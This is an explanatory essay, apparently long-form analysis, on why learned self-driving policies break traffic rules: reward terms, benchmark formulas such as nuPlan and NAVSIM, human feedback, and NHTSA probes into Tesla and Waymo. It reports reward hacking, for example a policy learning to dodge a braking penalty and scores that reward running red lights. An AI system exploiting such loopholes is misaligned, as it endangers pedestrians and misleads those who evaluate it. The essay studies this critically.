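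The car treated pedestrians similarly. In 64 scenarios, a pedestrian stood waiting at a crosswalk, and the car stopped in 39% of them. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the car stopped in 14% of cases, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. The researchers count driving behind as yielding, which brings the yielding rate to 85%. One would expect this difference from the reward, because the car has to avoid a person in the road but loses no reward by passing someone on the kerb. The policy also received no labels distinguishing pedestrians from vehicles, so it could only infer what an object was from features such as size and speed.

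The car learned to use the correct lane for turns almost perfectly, although the reward had no term for this rule. It started in the wrong lane for its next turn in 128 scenarios and failed to change lanes in time only once, though for left turns it tended to move over just one to three seconds before turning. The reward gave points for reaching waypoints along a legal route, and during training a car had to come within one to three metres of a waypoint to collect it. Using the correct lane therefore helped the car earn points, unlike giving way to the correct vehicle.

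### Why Gigaflow ran fewer red lights

Gigaflow used much the same reward and recorded almost no red-light violations. The table shows violation rates on three sets of CARLA routes.

| CARLA routes | Red lights, Tartu Transformer | Red lights, Gigaflow | Stop signs, Tartu Transformer | Stop signs, Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 2.20 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| LAV | 3.66 | 0.00 | 2.13 | 0.00 |
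| Longest6 | 2.82 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.03 |

The penalty weight does not explain the gap. Both projects drew the red-light penalty weight at random between 0 and 1, but a waypoint earned 1 point in Gigaflow and 0.25 in Tartu, so the Tartu policy had the heavier penalty relative to the reward for progress.

The longer a Gigaflow car waits at a red light, the less its later rewards are worth. The small time penalty switches off when the car stops, but the discount factor still multiplies later rewards by 0.999 for each 0.3-second step of delay. A ten-second wait therefore reduces them by about 3%, and a two-minute wait by about 33%. A car with three waypoints just beyond the junction would lose about 1 point by waiting two minutes, which is as much as the maximum red-light penalty.

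Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights in training to ten seconds to counter what they call the "impatient nature of discounted reward maximization". They report that the policy also waits at the much longer lights it sometimes meets in tests. They attribute this to the policy being reactive, meaning that it has no memory and cannot tell a light that has been red for a minute from one that has just changed. A policy with memory might behave differently. The Tartu researchers did not test this, since their Transformer had no memory either and they also kept their lights to ten seconds.

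A more plausible explanation is scale. Gigaflow's policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of driving, equivalent to 9,500 years, while the Tartu Transformer trained on 57 years. The Tartu networks were also about a tenth of the size. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues show that some skills, such as merging three flows of traffic into one around road closures without traffic lights, become reliable only very late in training. But it is not obvious why scale would fix these particular violations. More practice makes a policy better at earning reward, so it should also make the policy better at using any loophole that increases reward. Practice under one definition of a violation also does not teach a policy a different one.

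The other network in the Tartu study trained on 630 years of driving and had lower red-light rates on all three sets of routes. But it also completed much less of each route and got stuck more often, so the difference is hard to interpret.

The maps may matter more. Gigaflow trained on 128 altered versions of eight CARLA maps, so its simulated junctions resembled those in the test, and its stop lines may have matched CARLA's checks better. Even so, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute 16% of the policy's few remaining infractions in CARLA to "fuzzy" checks for red lights and stop signs. They do not say whether a stop line in Gigaflow also blocked the oncoming lane, which could determine whether the Tartu loophole existed there. The Tartu researchers believe that the two projects modelled traffic lights in very similar ways, and they do not explain the difference.

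Gigaflow's policy may have stopped at stop signs simply because its reward penalised running them. The main text of the Gigaflow paper lists such a penalty, but according to the appendix, the stop-line penalty applies only at red lights. The Tartu researchers noticed the conflict and could not be sure which was right.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues support the claim that good driving emerges with scale by reporting more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. They count only collisions and leaving the road as incidents, so the figure doesn't measure whether the policy stops at red lights. Stopping at red lights was in the reward from the start, and when the researchers lowered the red-light weight given to the trained policy, the same network became more likely to run lights. Scale made the policy a highly capable driver, but whether it obeyed red lights still depended on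 that weight.

*Pictura* (2026), which extends self-play to camera-like views, cites Gigaflow as showing that robust behaviour emerges at sufficient scale. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) found that benchmark scores improved in proportion to the amount of self-play. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads, because a policy that maximises reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people. The main-road cars that gave way to side-road cars in Tartu are an example of this.

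The Tartu researchers want both larger-scale training and explicit rules. Some rules are easy to add, such as a penalty for passing a pedestrian who is waiting to cross. Giving way is harder, and they have not found a general algorithm that determines whether a car yielded at a stop line. For rules like that, they suggest combining self-play with human driving data. Scale alone seems least likely to help with these rules. A larger network might learn to use stop lines to settle who goes first, but as long as the reward is the same whichever car goes first, training does not favour the convention in the traffic code.

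### How test scores combine progress and violations

The Tartu researchers found these violations because CARLA counts them and because they watched the recordings. Other widely used tests would have missed some of them.

CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route that the car completes by an infraction penalty, which starts at 1 and shrinks with each violation. Very different driving can therefore earn similar scores. On the Leaderboard routes, the Tartu Transformer scored 29 by completing 84% of the distance with an average infraction penalty of 0.41, and the other network scored 30 by completing 56% with an average penalty of 0.60.

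Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that running a red light in CARLA is penalised nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. If each red light the car ran multiplied its score by 0.7, a car that would otherwise finish the route cleanly would drop from 100 to 70 by running one light, and would gain nothing by arriving early. Running the light would raise its score only if waiting meant completing less than 70% of the route, for instance because the light was stuck. The deterrent weakens as violations add up, since a second red light would remove 21 points and a third about 15.

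nuPlan and NAVSIM, two benchmarks built from recorded drives, use short scenes and a different formula. Serious failures such as causing a collision or leaving the road multiply the score and can reduce it to zero. The remaining measures go into a weighted average:

score = (no collision) × (stays on the road) × … × weighted average of progress, time-to-collision, comfort and so on.

In nuPlan, the average also includes keeping to the speed limit, and a further multiplier covers driving in the right direction. The formula does not include traffic lights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that running a red light can therefore be an advantage in nuPlan, which strongly rewards progress and deducts comfort points for hard braking. A car that waits for a gap in the cross traffic and then runs the light keeps every multiplier at 1.

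The first version of NAVSIM has no traffic-light term either, and progress makes up about 42% of its weighted average, judging by the human drivers' scores in *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi. The drivers in the recordings had full or nearly full marks for everything except progress, where they scored 87.5, and their total was 94.8. The 12.5 points they lacked in progress therefore lowered their total by 5.2 points, or about 42% of 12.5.

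Xiaomi's best camera-based system scored 95.3 in total, higher than the human drivers. It scored lower on avoiding collisions (99.2 against 100), staying in the drivable area (99.4 against 100) and time-to-collision (97.3 against 100), but its progress score of 92.5 more than made up for this. In the paper's examples, the human hesitates or stays stopped although the road ahead is clear, and the system drives on. Driving on may well be better in those scenes, but it would also score higher if the human had stopped for a reason that the score does not measure.

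NAVSIM's second version does include traffic lights in its score. In Xiaomi's comparison, every system scored between 97.6 and 100 on that measure, while progress scores ranged from 62.6 to 100, so the traffic-light measure did little to distinguish the systems.

| Score | How progress enters | What running a red light costs |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Share of the route completed, multiplied by the infraction penalty | Nearly as much as hitting a vehicle |
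| nuPlan | Part of a weighted average | Nothing, unless it causes a crash or another counted fault |
| NAVSIM, first version | About 42% of a weighted average | Nothing, unless it causes a crash or another counted fault |
| NAVSIM, second version | Part of a weighted average | Counted, unless the recorded human did the same |

A driving system can also use the score it is tested on to choose its path. Xiaomi's camera-based planner proposes 64 paths and predicts how each would do on six measures from the NAVSIM benchmark. It then combines the predictions using the benchmark's formula and follows the path with the highest total. None of the six measures covers traffic lights, so the planner, like the test, does not penalise a path for running a red light.

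### A traffic-light reward that lowered the score

Xiaomi's researchers also measured what happens when a policy gains a rule that the test doesn't score. Their camera-based planner learns from DriveRL, a policy trained by reinforcement learning in scenes built from nuPlan recordings. DriveRL's reward covers collisions, leaving the road, reaching a goal and six aspects of driving quality, including comfort and speeding. It has no term for traffic lights, and the researchers recorded red-light violations only as a diagnostic.

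In a separate, smaller training set-up, the policy first received the state of the traffic lights as an input, with no reward for obeying them. All six nuPlan scores rose, by between 0.29 and 1.86 points, probably because the colour of a light helps the policy predict what other traffic will do.

After a red-light term was added to the reward, the violation rate fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six scores fell too. The scores come from three sets of scenes, each run once with recorded traffic and once with traffic that reacts to the car.

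| nuPlan scenes | Change with recorded traffic | Change with reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Val14 | −1.21 | −1.84 |
| Test14-hard | −3.14 | −2.69 |
| Test14-random | −1.43 | −1.30 |

The researchers call this a trade-off and point out that nuPlan does not score traffic lights. The policy therefore got no credit for the improvement, but that doesn't fully explain why its score fell. A scene is worth at most 100 points, so if the new reward prevented violations in 1.85% of scenes, those scenes could lower the average by at most 1.85 points, even if stopping at the light reduced each of them to zero. The policy lost more than that on both versions of Test14-hard. Unless violations were much more common there, the new reward must also have changed how the policy drove in other scenes. It may have braked harder for lights or waited when it should have gone. Some of the lights may also have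 been wrong, since Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention incorrect and missing traffic-light states in the recorded data.

A team that wants to top the nuPlan ranking has a reason to leave out the traffic-light reward. In the smaller set-up, adding that reward lowered the score on Val14 with reactive traffic by 1.84 points. The record-setting version of DriveRL was trained without it and beat the previous best published score, Gigaflow's, by 0.45 points on the same test. *DriveZero* also describes running DriveRL on a small fleet of real vehicles after training on the company's own recordings, but does not specify whether that version's reward covered traffic lights.

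Researchers can select for traffic violations without meaning to, because they try many versions of a policy and keep the one that scores best. If running red lights raises the score even slightly, the versions they keep will tend to do it more often, and the published figures will not show it. Xiaomi's researchers draw a similar lesson and recommend reporting the violation rate next to the overall score.

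### Violations that the human driver also committed

Xiaomi's violation rates of 3.88% and 2.03% exclude red-light violations where the human driver in the original recording also ran the light. The researchers took this filter from NAVSIM, which does not penalise a fault that the recorded driver also committed.

Such a filter reduces noise in the score by not penalising a policy for a violation that the recorded driver also appears to commit. If a recorded driver appears to go through a red light, the label may be wrong, or the driver may have had a reason that the data does not capture. But some human drivers really do run red lights, and the filter excuses a policy for doing the same.

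In an invented example, the recorded human drivers actually ran the light in 30 of 1,000 red-light scenes. A policy that copies them runs the same 30 lights, and the filter reduces its count to zero. Another policy runs only ten, all in scenes where the human stopped, so its count stays at ten and it gets a worse result than the first policy despite committing a third as many violations.

With the filter, the score therefore measures whether a policy breaks the rule where people did not, rather than whether it obeys the law. This particularly favours imitation learning, because a policy that copies human drivers tends to break rules where they do. Deriving a car's speed from human driving instead of the posted limit has a similar effect. The distortion is small if nearly all the excused violations are labelling errors, and larger if many are real. Reporting the violation rate with and without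 the filter would show how many violations it removes, but someone would have to watch the excused scenes to find out which were real.

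## How the occupant's preferences reach the policy

NAVSIM's filter affects only the test, but recorded driving can also shape the training objective. So can the people in the car, through their ratings, takeovers and choice of driving style. A policy can learn to drive impatiently from any of these sources, even if no designer deliberately lowers a penalty weight.

### Habits copied from human drivers

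Suppose that in a set of recordings, 70% of drivers stop at a stop sign when nobody else is around, and 30% roll through at 3 metres per second. What a policy learns from these drivers depends on how training measures the match between its driving and theirs.

If training minimises the squared difference in speed, the best answer is the average, 0.9 metres per second. The car then creeps over the line every time, which none of the drivers did. If the policy instead assigns a probability to each action, the best match gives a 30% probability to rolling through. A car that picks its actions at random with these probabilities rolls through three times in ten, while a car that always takes the most likely action always stops. If 60% of the drivers had rolled through, the car that always takes the most likely action would never stop. More recordings would make these results more precise, but no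 closer to what the law requires.

Human driving can also influence a policy through the reward function, even when the policy never imitates anyone. Rowe and colleagues trained a policy by self-play in scenes built from recorded drives. Their reward function sets each car's "speed limit" at the top speed the human driver reached in the recording, plus a tolerance of 1 to 5. It subtracts up to 1 point for every step in which the car exceeds that limit, as much as the car earns for reaching its goal.

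The paper gives no unit for the tolerance. If it is metres per second, a driver who reached 54 km/h in a 50 km/h zone would set the term's limit between about 58 and 72 km/h. A driver who sat in a queue on the same road and never exceeded 18 km/h would set it between about 22 and 36 km/h. The term therefore penalises a car for driving much faster than one person did on one trip. A driver who speeds raises the term's limit, and even if the driver kept exactly to the speed limit, the policy could exceed it without incurring this penalty.

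As with the Tartu policy, the researchers can choose a driving style after training. In the "careful-driver" style, the penalties for collisions and red lights are at their maximum, but the penalty for speeding is zero and the tolerance is at its highest value, 5. The simulator also caps the speed of cars that the policy controls directly, so if the cap equals the limit in the reward, those cars could never incur the speeding penalty, whatever its size. This reward does not use the posted speed limit.

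### Small amounts of human data in self-play

Policies trained by self-play coordinate well with copies of themselves but may confuse people, as when the Tartu policy gave way to cars that should have waited. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tried to correct this with as little as ten minutes of human driving data.

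Cornelisse and colleagues use a simple reward. A car earns 1 point for getting within two metres of its destination and loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The reward has no time penalty, but a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second still favours arriving sooner. The policy took an average of 3.8 seconds to finish these short drives without human data and 6.4 seconds with it. Discounting reduces a point earned after 3.8 seconds to 0.68 and a point earned after 6.4 seconds to 0.53, so the slower drive earns almost a quarter less for arriving. Cornelisse and colleagues observe that a human driver wants to arrive on time rather than as quickly as possible.

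To slow the policy down, they first trained a small network, the anchor, to imitate the human recordings, and then froze it. Next they trained the driving policy from scratch by self-play, with an added penalty for differing from the anchor:

training loss = reinforcement learning loss + 0.075 × D(anchor, policy).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The researchers compute it in the situations the policy itself reaches, so the anchor also guides the policy in places where no human drove.

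They then put each policy into 10,000 recorded scenes that it had not trained on, with all other road users repeating their recorded movements.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Leaving the road |
|---|---|---|
| None (self-play only) | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 52 days (imitation only) | 1.6% | 1.1% |

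Anchoring the policy to half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and the remaining crashes were milder. The share of crashes that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. In the videos, the anchored cars kept longer gaps, cut in less and gave way more at junctions. But they also left the road about twice as often, which the headline result omits. The other road users were recordings that could not react to the car, so these figures are only a rough guide to how it would perform around real people.

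The policy became more considerate, but the measurements do not show whether it became more law-abiding, because none of them covers red lights, stop signs or legal speed limits. The policy's listed inputs are the car's own state, nearby road users, and the lanes, lines and edges of the road. They do not include traffic lights, so the policy could have learned to stop at a red light only indirectly, from the movement of other traffic.

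The method could even preserve the anchor's bad habits. This form of D grows without limit as the policy's probability of an action the anchor sometimes takes approaches zero. If the anchor rolled through 30% of empty stop signs, D would penalise a policy that almost never did so, and nothing in the reward would offset that penalty. A separate penalty for running stop signs could outweigh D, but the designer would again have to choose its weight.

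Much therefore depends on whose driving the anchor copies. Cornelisse and colleagues used only the recordings of Waymo's own cars, which were driven by experts. They did so mainly because the data was cleaner, but they also point out that the quality of other drivers' behaviour can't be guaranteed. The imitation-only model in the table, by contrast, was trained on all the vehicles in each scene. *SPACeR* anchors self-play to a large model of human driving, which Cornelisse and colleagues say was trained on the full set of 500,000 scenes. A larger anchor may capture more of how people drive, including how they break the rules.

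### Ratings, comparisons and takeovers

People can also influence a policy by judging its driving. The usual method is to show somebody two drives, A and B, and ask which is better. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each drive a score r, so that the scores predict the answers:

probability of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Training finds the scores that make the recorded answers most likely. If 80% of people prefer A to B, the best fit scores A 1.39 points higher. These scores then serve as the reward for training the driving policy.

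*Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an earlier lane-changing system whose reward model learned from pairs of short driving segments, and another system that based its reward on preferences about safety. The paper's own method fine-tunes a model towards human preferences and adds an imitation term to preserve the model's original ability to predict traffic.

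The scores can only reflect what the judges noticed. Suppose the judges are passengers comparing two drives. Drive A runs a red light and saves 20 seconds, while drive B waits. Of the passengers who don't notice the light, 80% prefer A. Those who do notice always prefer B. If one passenger in ten notices, 72% of all passengers prefer A, and the reward model scores the illegal drive 0.94 points higher. B gets the higher score only if more than 37.5% of passengers notice the light. Asking more passengers doesn't help, because they would overlook the same things.

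These numbers are invented, but passengers probably do notice delay more than danger to others. Everybody in the car feels a long wait or a hard stop, but a passenger looking at a phone may not see that a cyclist had to brake. Crashes are also too rare to correct the scores. If one crossing in 200 ends in a crash, as in the earlier red-light example, the passengers in the other 199 experience only the time saved. A developer could reduce the bias by also asking pedestrians and cyclists for ratings, or by telling the judges which rules each drive broke.

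A star rating at the end of a trip has the same bias and carries less information, since it doesn't show which part of the drive the passenger liked.

Takeovers, in which a supervising driver overrides the system, give more specific feedback. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) trains a driving model further on takeover data, and *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) derives preferences from the moments when people step in. Braking before a red light is a useful correction, but a driver who presses the accelerator because the car is waiting too long at an empty stop sign teaches the policy to wait less. If training treats the absence of a takeover as approval, it also reinforces every violation the driver tolerates.

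This route is an inference for cars on sale or carrying passengers today. Neither Waymo nor Tesla has published the terms of its reward, and companies can collect ratings and takeovers for purposes other than training, such as finding software faults. The argument is about how these signals would affect a policy if a developer trained on them without correction.

### A driving style the passenger selects

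Passengers can also state their preferences directly. Commercial systems already offer such choices. Tesla, for example, has driving profiles and wants to offer a speed margin in Europe. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, from June 2026, describes a research system and gives its formulas. A passenger speaks to a simulated taxi, and a language model turns the request into one of three commands: fast, comfort or stop. The system asks the passenger to confirm before the car acts. In a test on 33 requests, the model misclassified only one, a request to stop, as comfort.

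There are two driving policies, one trained for each style, and both also follow the stop command. Their rewards differ in only a few terms.

| What the car does | Fast | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Drives at or below the speed limit | up to +3, in proportion to speed | up to +1.5, in proportion to speed |
| Keeps a typical human gap to the car ahead | weight 3 | weight 1.5 |
| Comes within two seconds of a collision | growing penalty, weight 2 | same |
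| Accelerates or brakes jerkily | no penalty | −jerk² |
| Exceeds the speed limit | −10 | −10 |
| Runs a red light or fails to yield at a pedestrian crossing | −10 | −10 |
| Stops without a reason | −10 | −10 |
| Stops correctly for a light or pedestrian | +2 | +2 |
| Collides | −50 | −50 |

The passenger's choice sensibly leaves the penalties for breaking the law unchanged, but it changes the rewards those penalties have to outweigh. Counting only the speed and traffic-rule terms, a second at the speed limit earns the fast car 3 points and the comfort car 1.5, while a second of correct waiting earns either car 2. During that second, the fast car therefore earns more by driving and the comfort car earns more by waiting.

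An earlier version of the reward penalised the car if it had not braked within a set distance of a red light or pedestrian crossing. With a long distance, the car stopped too early, but when the researchers shortened it, the policy learned to break the rule without incurring the penalty. They solved this by placing an invisible, stationary car at the stop line whenever the light was yellow or red, so that the policy could treat a red light like the back of a queue.

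Neither policy had a collision in 25 test drives per style. The car averaged 4.51 metres per second in fast mode and 4.40 in comfort mode, a difference of less than 3%. The gap to the vehicle ahead changed far more, from 6.4 seconds in comfort mode to 3.0 in fast mode. The passenger who asked for speed mostly got a car that followed others more closely, though a three-second gap is not dangerous. The paper reports that the policies respected traffic rules, but its results tables include only collisions, not red-light violations.

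### How sure the car must be that the light is red

The reward penalises a needless stop as heavily as running a red light. This does little harm in the simulation, because the policy always receives the true colour of the light. In a real car, glare, a dirty camera or a lorry in the way may make the colour uncertain. The following calculation uses the published formula but does not appear in the paper.

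Let u be the probability that the light is red. If the car stops, it earns 2 points when the light is red and loses 10 when it isn't, so on average it earns 2u − 10(1 − u), or 12u − 10. If it drives on, it loses 10 points when the light is red, an average of −10u. Stopping pays when

12u − 10 > −10u,

which means that u has to exceed 10 ÷ 22, or about 45%.

A car that drives on also gets points for its speed. At the speed limit, the fast car gets 3 points, so stopping scores higher than driving on only when 12u − 10 > 3 − 10u, which means u must be above 59%. For the comfort car, the threshold is 52%. The last column below omits the penalty for needless stops and changes nothing else.

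| Terms counted | Stopping pays above | Without the penalty for needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic rules only | 45% | 0% |
| Traffic rules and speed, comfort | 52% | 12.5% |
| Traffic rules and speed, fast | 59% | 25% |

At a light that is 55% likely to be red, a car that prioritises comfort stops, while one that prioritises speed drives through. The passenger asked only for a faster ride, but the request also raised how likely a red light must be before the car stops.

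The penalty for needless stops is useful because a car that brakes at every doubtful light holds up traffic and may get hit from behind. But stopping needlessly and running a red light do not cause equal harm. For the fast car to stop at a light that is only 10% likely to be red, the red-light penalty would have to rise from 10 to 118 points, more than twice the penalty for a collision. Reducing the penalty for needless stops would be simpler.

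The calculation covers a single step and leaves out the penalty for driving on that would apply if the system placed the invisible car at the stop line. Uncertainty about the light would also make it uncertain whether the system would place the car.

### The cars people endorse and the cars they would buy

If occupants can influence the objective, it matters how much weight they would give to other people. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) provides the best-known evidence, from six online surveys of 1,928 US participants about crashes in which a car must sacrifice either its passengers or people on the road.

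In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval fell to 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian. Participants mostly held to their moral view even when they imagined themselves in the car with a relative, but they were much less willing to buy a car that would act on it. They wanted other people to own cars that minimised deaths, but preferred to own one that protected its passengers.

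Regulation did not resolve the conflict. In the last survey, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy a self-driving car. The median was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such a requirement might delay the adoption of cars that would prevent many more crashes than the number that involve such dilemmas.

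A much larger study, *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), confirmed only the moral half of this result. Awad and colleagues collected almost 40 million decisions about similar dilemmas from people in 233 countries and territories. A preference for saving more lives was among the strongest they found, and people on the whole slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers. Awad and colleagues did not ask which car people would buy, so the study did not test for a gap between moral preferences and buying choices.

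The surveys are weaker evidence about ordinary driving. Participants knew who would die, whereas a car that runs a red light imposes a small risk on people it may never encounter. What people say about buying a car that doesn't exist yet is also a poor guide to sales. Still, if people prefer a car that protects them even when told that strangers would die as a result, they are unlikely to object more strongly to one that delays someone else by a few seconds. A company that designs the car's objective to please buyers would have a commercial reason to make it occupant-centred.

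### An ethical control set by the occupant

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes a control that lets the occupant choose explicitly, before the trip, whose lives the car should prioritise. The altruistic setting at one end gives priority to other people, the egoistic setting at the other end gives priority to the passengers, and the middle setting treats everyone's life as equally important.

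Their argument for letting the occupant set the control is mainly legal. A human driver who saves their own life by causing someone else's death may have a defence of necessity, because the law does not always require self-sacrifice. A programmer who makes the same decision months earlier is in no danger and can hardly claim that defence. If the occupant sets the control, a person whose life is at stake makes the decision and is responsible for it.

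However, the driver's excuse rests partly on having no time to think, and someone who selects the egoistic setting before a trip does have time. The pedestrian whose life the setting discounts has no say in the choice. In a robotaxi, it is also unclear who should control the setting when passengers disagree, or whether the operator should offer it.

Gogoll and Müller (2017) raise a broader objection in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*. They argue that letting people choose their own setting creates a prisoner's dilemma. An egoistic car protects its owner better, whatever others choose. But if everyone chooses one, all are worse off than if they had cooperated, because the other cars add more danger than each person's own car can offset. Gogoll and Müller conclude that a single compulsory setting that minimises overall harm would better serve people's own interests.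 Bonnefon and colleagues' survey answers suggest that many buyers would choose a setting that favours themselves.

Contissa and colleagues had unavoidable crashes in mind, but in a learned policy such a control could affect how the car drives at every junction. The technology is nearly available, since the policies from Tartu and from Rowe and colleagues already take reward weights as inputs. If the control changed the harm term H in the red-light example, a car on the egoistic setting would count only the occupant's harm and run the light after 35 seconds, while one on the equal setting would wait for 42. A fully altruistic car would run it after 39 seconds, sooner than on the equal setting, because it would ignore the danger to its own passenger. To keep the control from affecting everyday driving, the designer would have to restrict it to situations where a crash is already unavoidable,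 and the car would have to recognise those situations reliably.

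## Traffic violations recorded on public roads

In a simulator, anyone who has the reward function can check whether breaking a rule increased the car's reward, but outsiders studying cars on public roads have to rely on videos, complaints, crash reports and whatever the company provides. In the United States, much of this material goes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle-safety regulator, which can investigate a suspected defect and order a recall. A recall for a software fault is usually an over-the-air update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also investigates, but it can only make recommendations.

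Each of the four causes should leave different evidence. A designer's choice should appear in a settings menu or a release note, and bad remote advice should appear in a message log. If the car misread the scene, its logs should show the wrong colour for the light or no light. A learned trade-off is harder to establish because it requires showing that the car identified the signal correctly, that it was not following a setting or a person's instruction, and that it breaks the rule more often where doing so saves more time.

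### Tesla's rolling stops and the Mad Max profile

The best-documented violation was one that Tesla's designers chose to allow. In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because a function in the test version of Full Self-Driving let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. According to Tesla's recall report to NHTSA, the car did this only if it detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries, and it disabled the function with a software update.

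These conditions are much the same as those at the empty junction in the red-light example, where only the penalty weight keeps the car at the line. Tesla's engineers decided in advance that a full stop was unnecessary in these conditions. A policy trained with a low penalty weight could have learned to drive the same way, and the car would have looked identical on video, so only Tesla's documents show that the behaviour was chosen by engineers.

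In October 2025, Tesla added a driving profile called Mad Max. Tesla said in its release notes that the profile would drive faster and change lanes more often than the existing Hurry profile. The press soon reported that cars in this mode were exceeding the speed limit and rolling through stop signs. NHTSA told Reuters that it was in contact with Tesla about the mode and that the human driver was responsible for obeying the law.

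The extra speed is again a designer's choice, since Tesla offered it and the driver selected it. The rolling stops are harder to classify, because Tesla had announced only speed and lane changes. A profile that gives more weight to speed can also change how a policy treats other rules. In the research taxi that took spoken requests, the fast style required a higher probability that a light was red before stopping had the better expected reward, although the red-light penalty was the same. Counting rolling stops at the same junctions under each Tesla profile would show whether Tesla's profiles have a similar effect.

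### Red lights and wrong-way driving with FSD engaged

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, into traffic violations by Tesla cars with FSD engaged. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the opening summary from its Office of Defects Investigation, covers an estimated 2.9 million cars. It lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths.

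| Alleged violation | Crash reports filed by Tesla | Complaints | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop, or stay stopped, at a red light | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way into a road | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Some complaints alleged more than one of these failures, so the rows overlap. The counts also cannot be used to calculate a violation rate, because drivers choose whether to complain and NHTSA did not yet have the number of miles driven with FSD.

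In at least some of the red-light incidents, the car appeared to stop completely and then drive into the junction while the light was still red. It had presumably detected some reason to stop, so this could be a learned trade-off in which avoiding a longer wait outweighs obeying the light. But the car might also have mistaken another lane's green arrow for its own, or treated the red light like a stop sign. Some drivers complained that the car's display showed the wrong colour for the light, which suggests that the car misread it.

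Several of the incidents happened at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. The clustering and the local fix suggest an awkwardly placed signal or a map error, but an unusually long red light could also produce a cluster if the driving policy trades off obeying signals against saving the occupant time.

In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for evidence that could distinguish between these explanations. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) required Tesla to provide a timeline for each crash, starting 30 seconds before the violation. The timeline had to include how the system classified the signal, whether that classification was correct, what the system planned to do, and whether the driver steered, braked or accelerated. If the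 timeline showed that the system classified a light as red and still planned to cross, it would rule out a misread signal as the cause.

Tesla also had to explain how the system is designed to respond to traffic signals, which should reveal any deliberate exception. However, none of the letter's eleven requests mentions the training objective. Even with complete answers, NHTSA might learn that a car detected a red light and crossed it without any instruction to do so, but not why training had produced that behaviour.

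At Tesla's request, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) extended the deadline for most of the answers from 19 January to 23 February. Tesla still had to check 8,313 records by hand, from a keyword search that had returned a lot of irrelevant material. After that, it expected to process about ten incidents a week. At that pace, it would need eight weeks to process the 80 reports NHTSA already had, if each concerned a separate incident.

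NHTSA's documents up to that point contain no finding that FSD is defective. In March 2026, Electrek still described the investigation as ongoing. That month, NHTSA upgraded a separate Tesla investigation, into how FSD performs in poor visibility, to a more advanced stage.

### Speeding in school zones

A newer case, with much less evidence, concerns Tesla's robotaxis. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened petition DP26010, in which a member of the public alleges that the robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) for the petition estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles and lists four reports, none involving a crash and three of them social media videos.

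NHTSA has not yet opened a defect investigation into these claims. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, calculates that the agency has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the request. He also suggests that the estimate may include cars that Tesla has certified in Texas but doesn't yet operate.

Even if the videos are genuine, they do not establish why the cars were speeding. The cars may have misread the limit, since school-zone limits often apply only at certain hours or while a beacon flashes. A Belgian safety group has found that Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). Alternatively, Tesla may have allowed its robotaxis a margin above the limit, as it wants to do for supervised cars in Europe, or the policy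 may have learned that speeding increases its reward. A log of the limit each car identified would at least distinguish a misreading from the other two explanations.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and stay stopped. NHTSA began investigating Waymo's compliance with this kind of rule on 17 October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed one of its robotaxis driving around a stopped bus. Most of the known cases come from Austin, where cameras on the buses record passing vehicles. An NHTSA official's email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), cites 19 violations that the school district had documented by 24 November. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over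 School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. The difference between the cities may be due more to their cameras than to how the cars drove.

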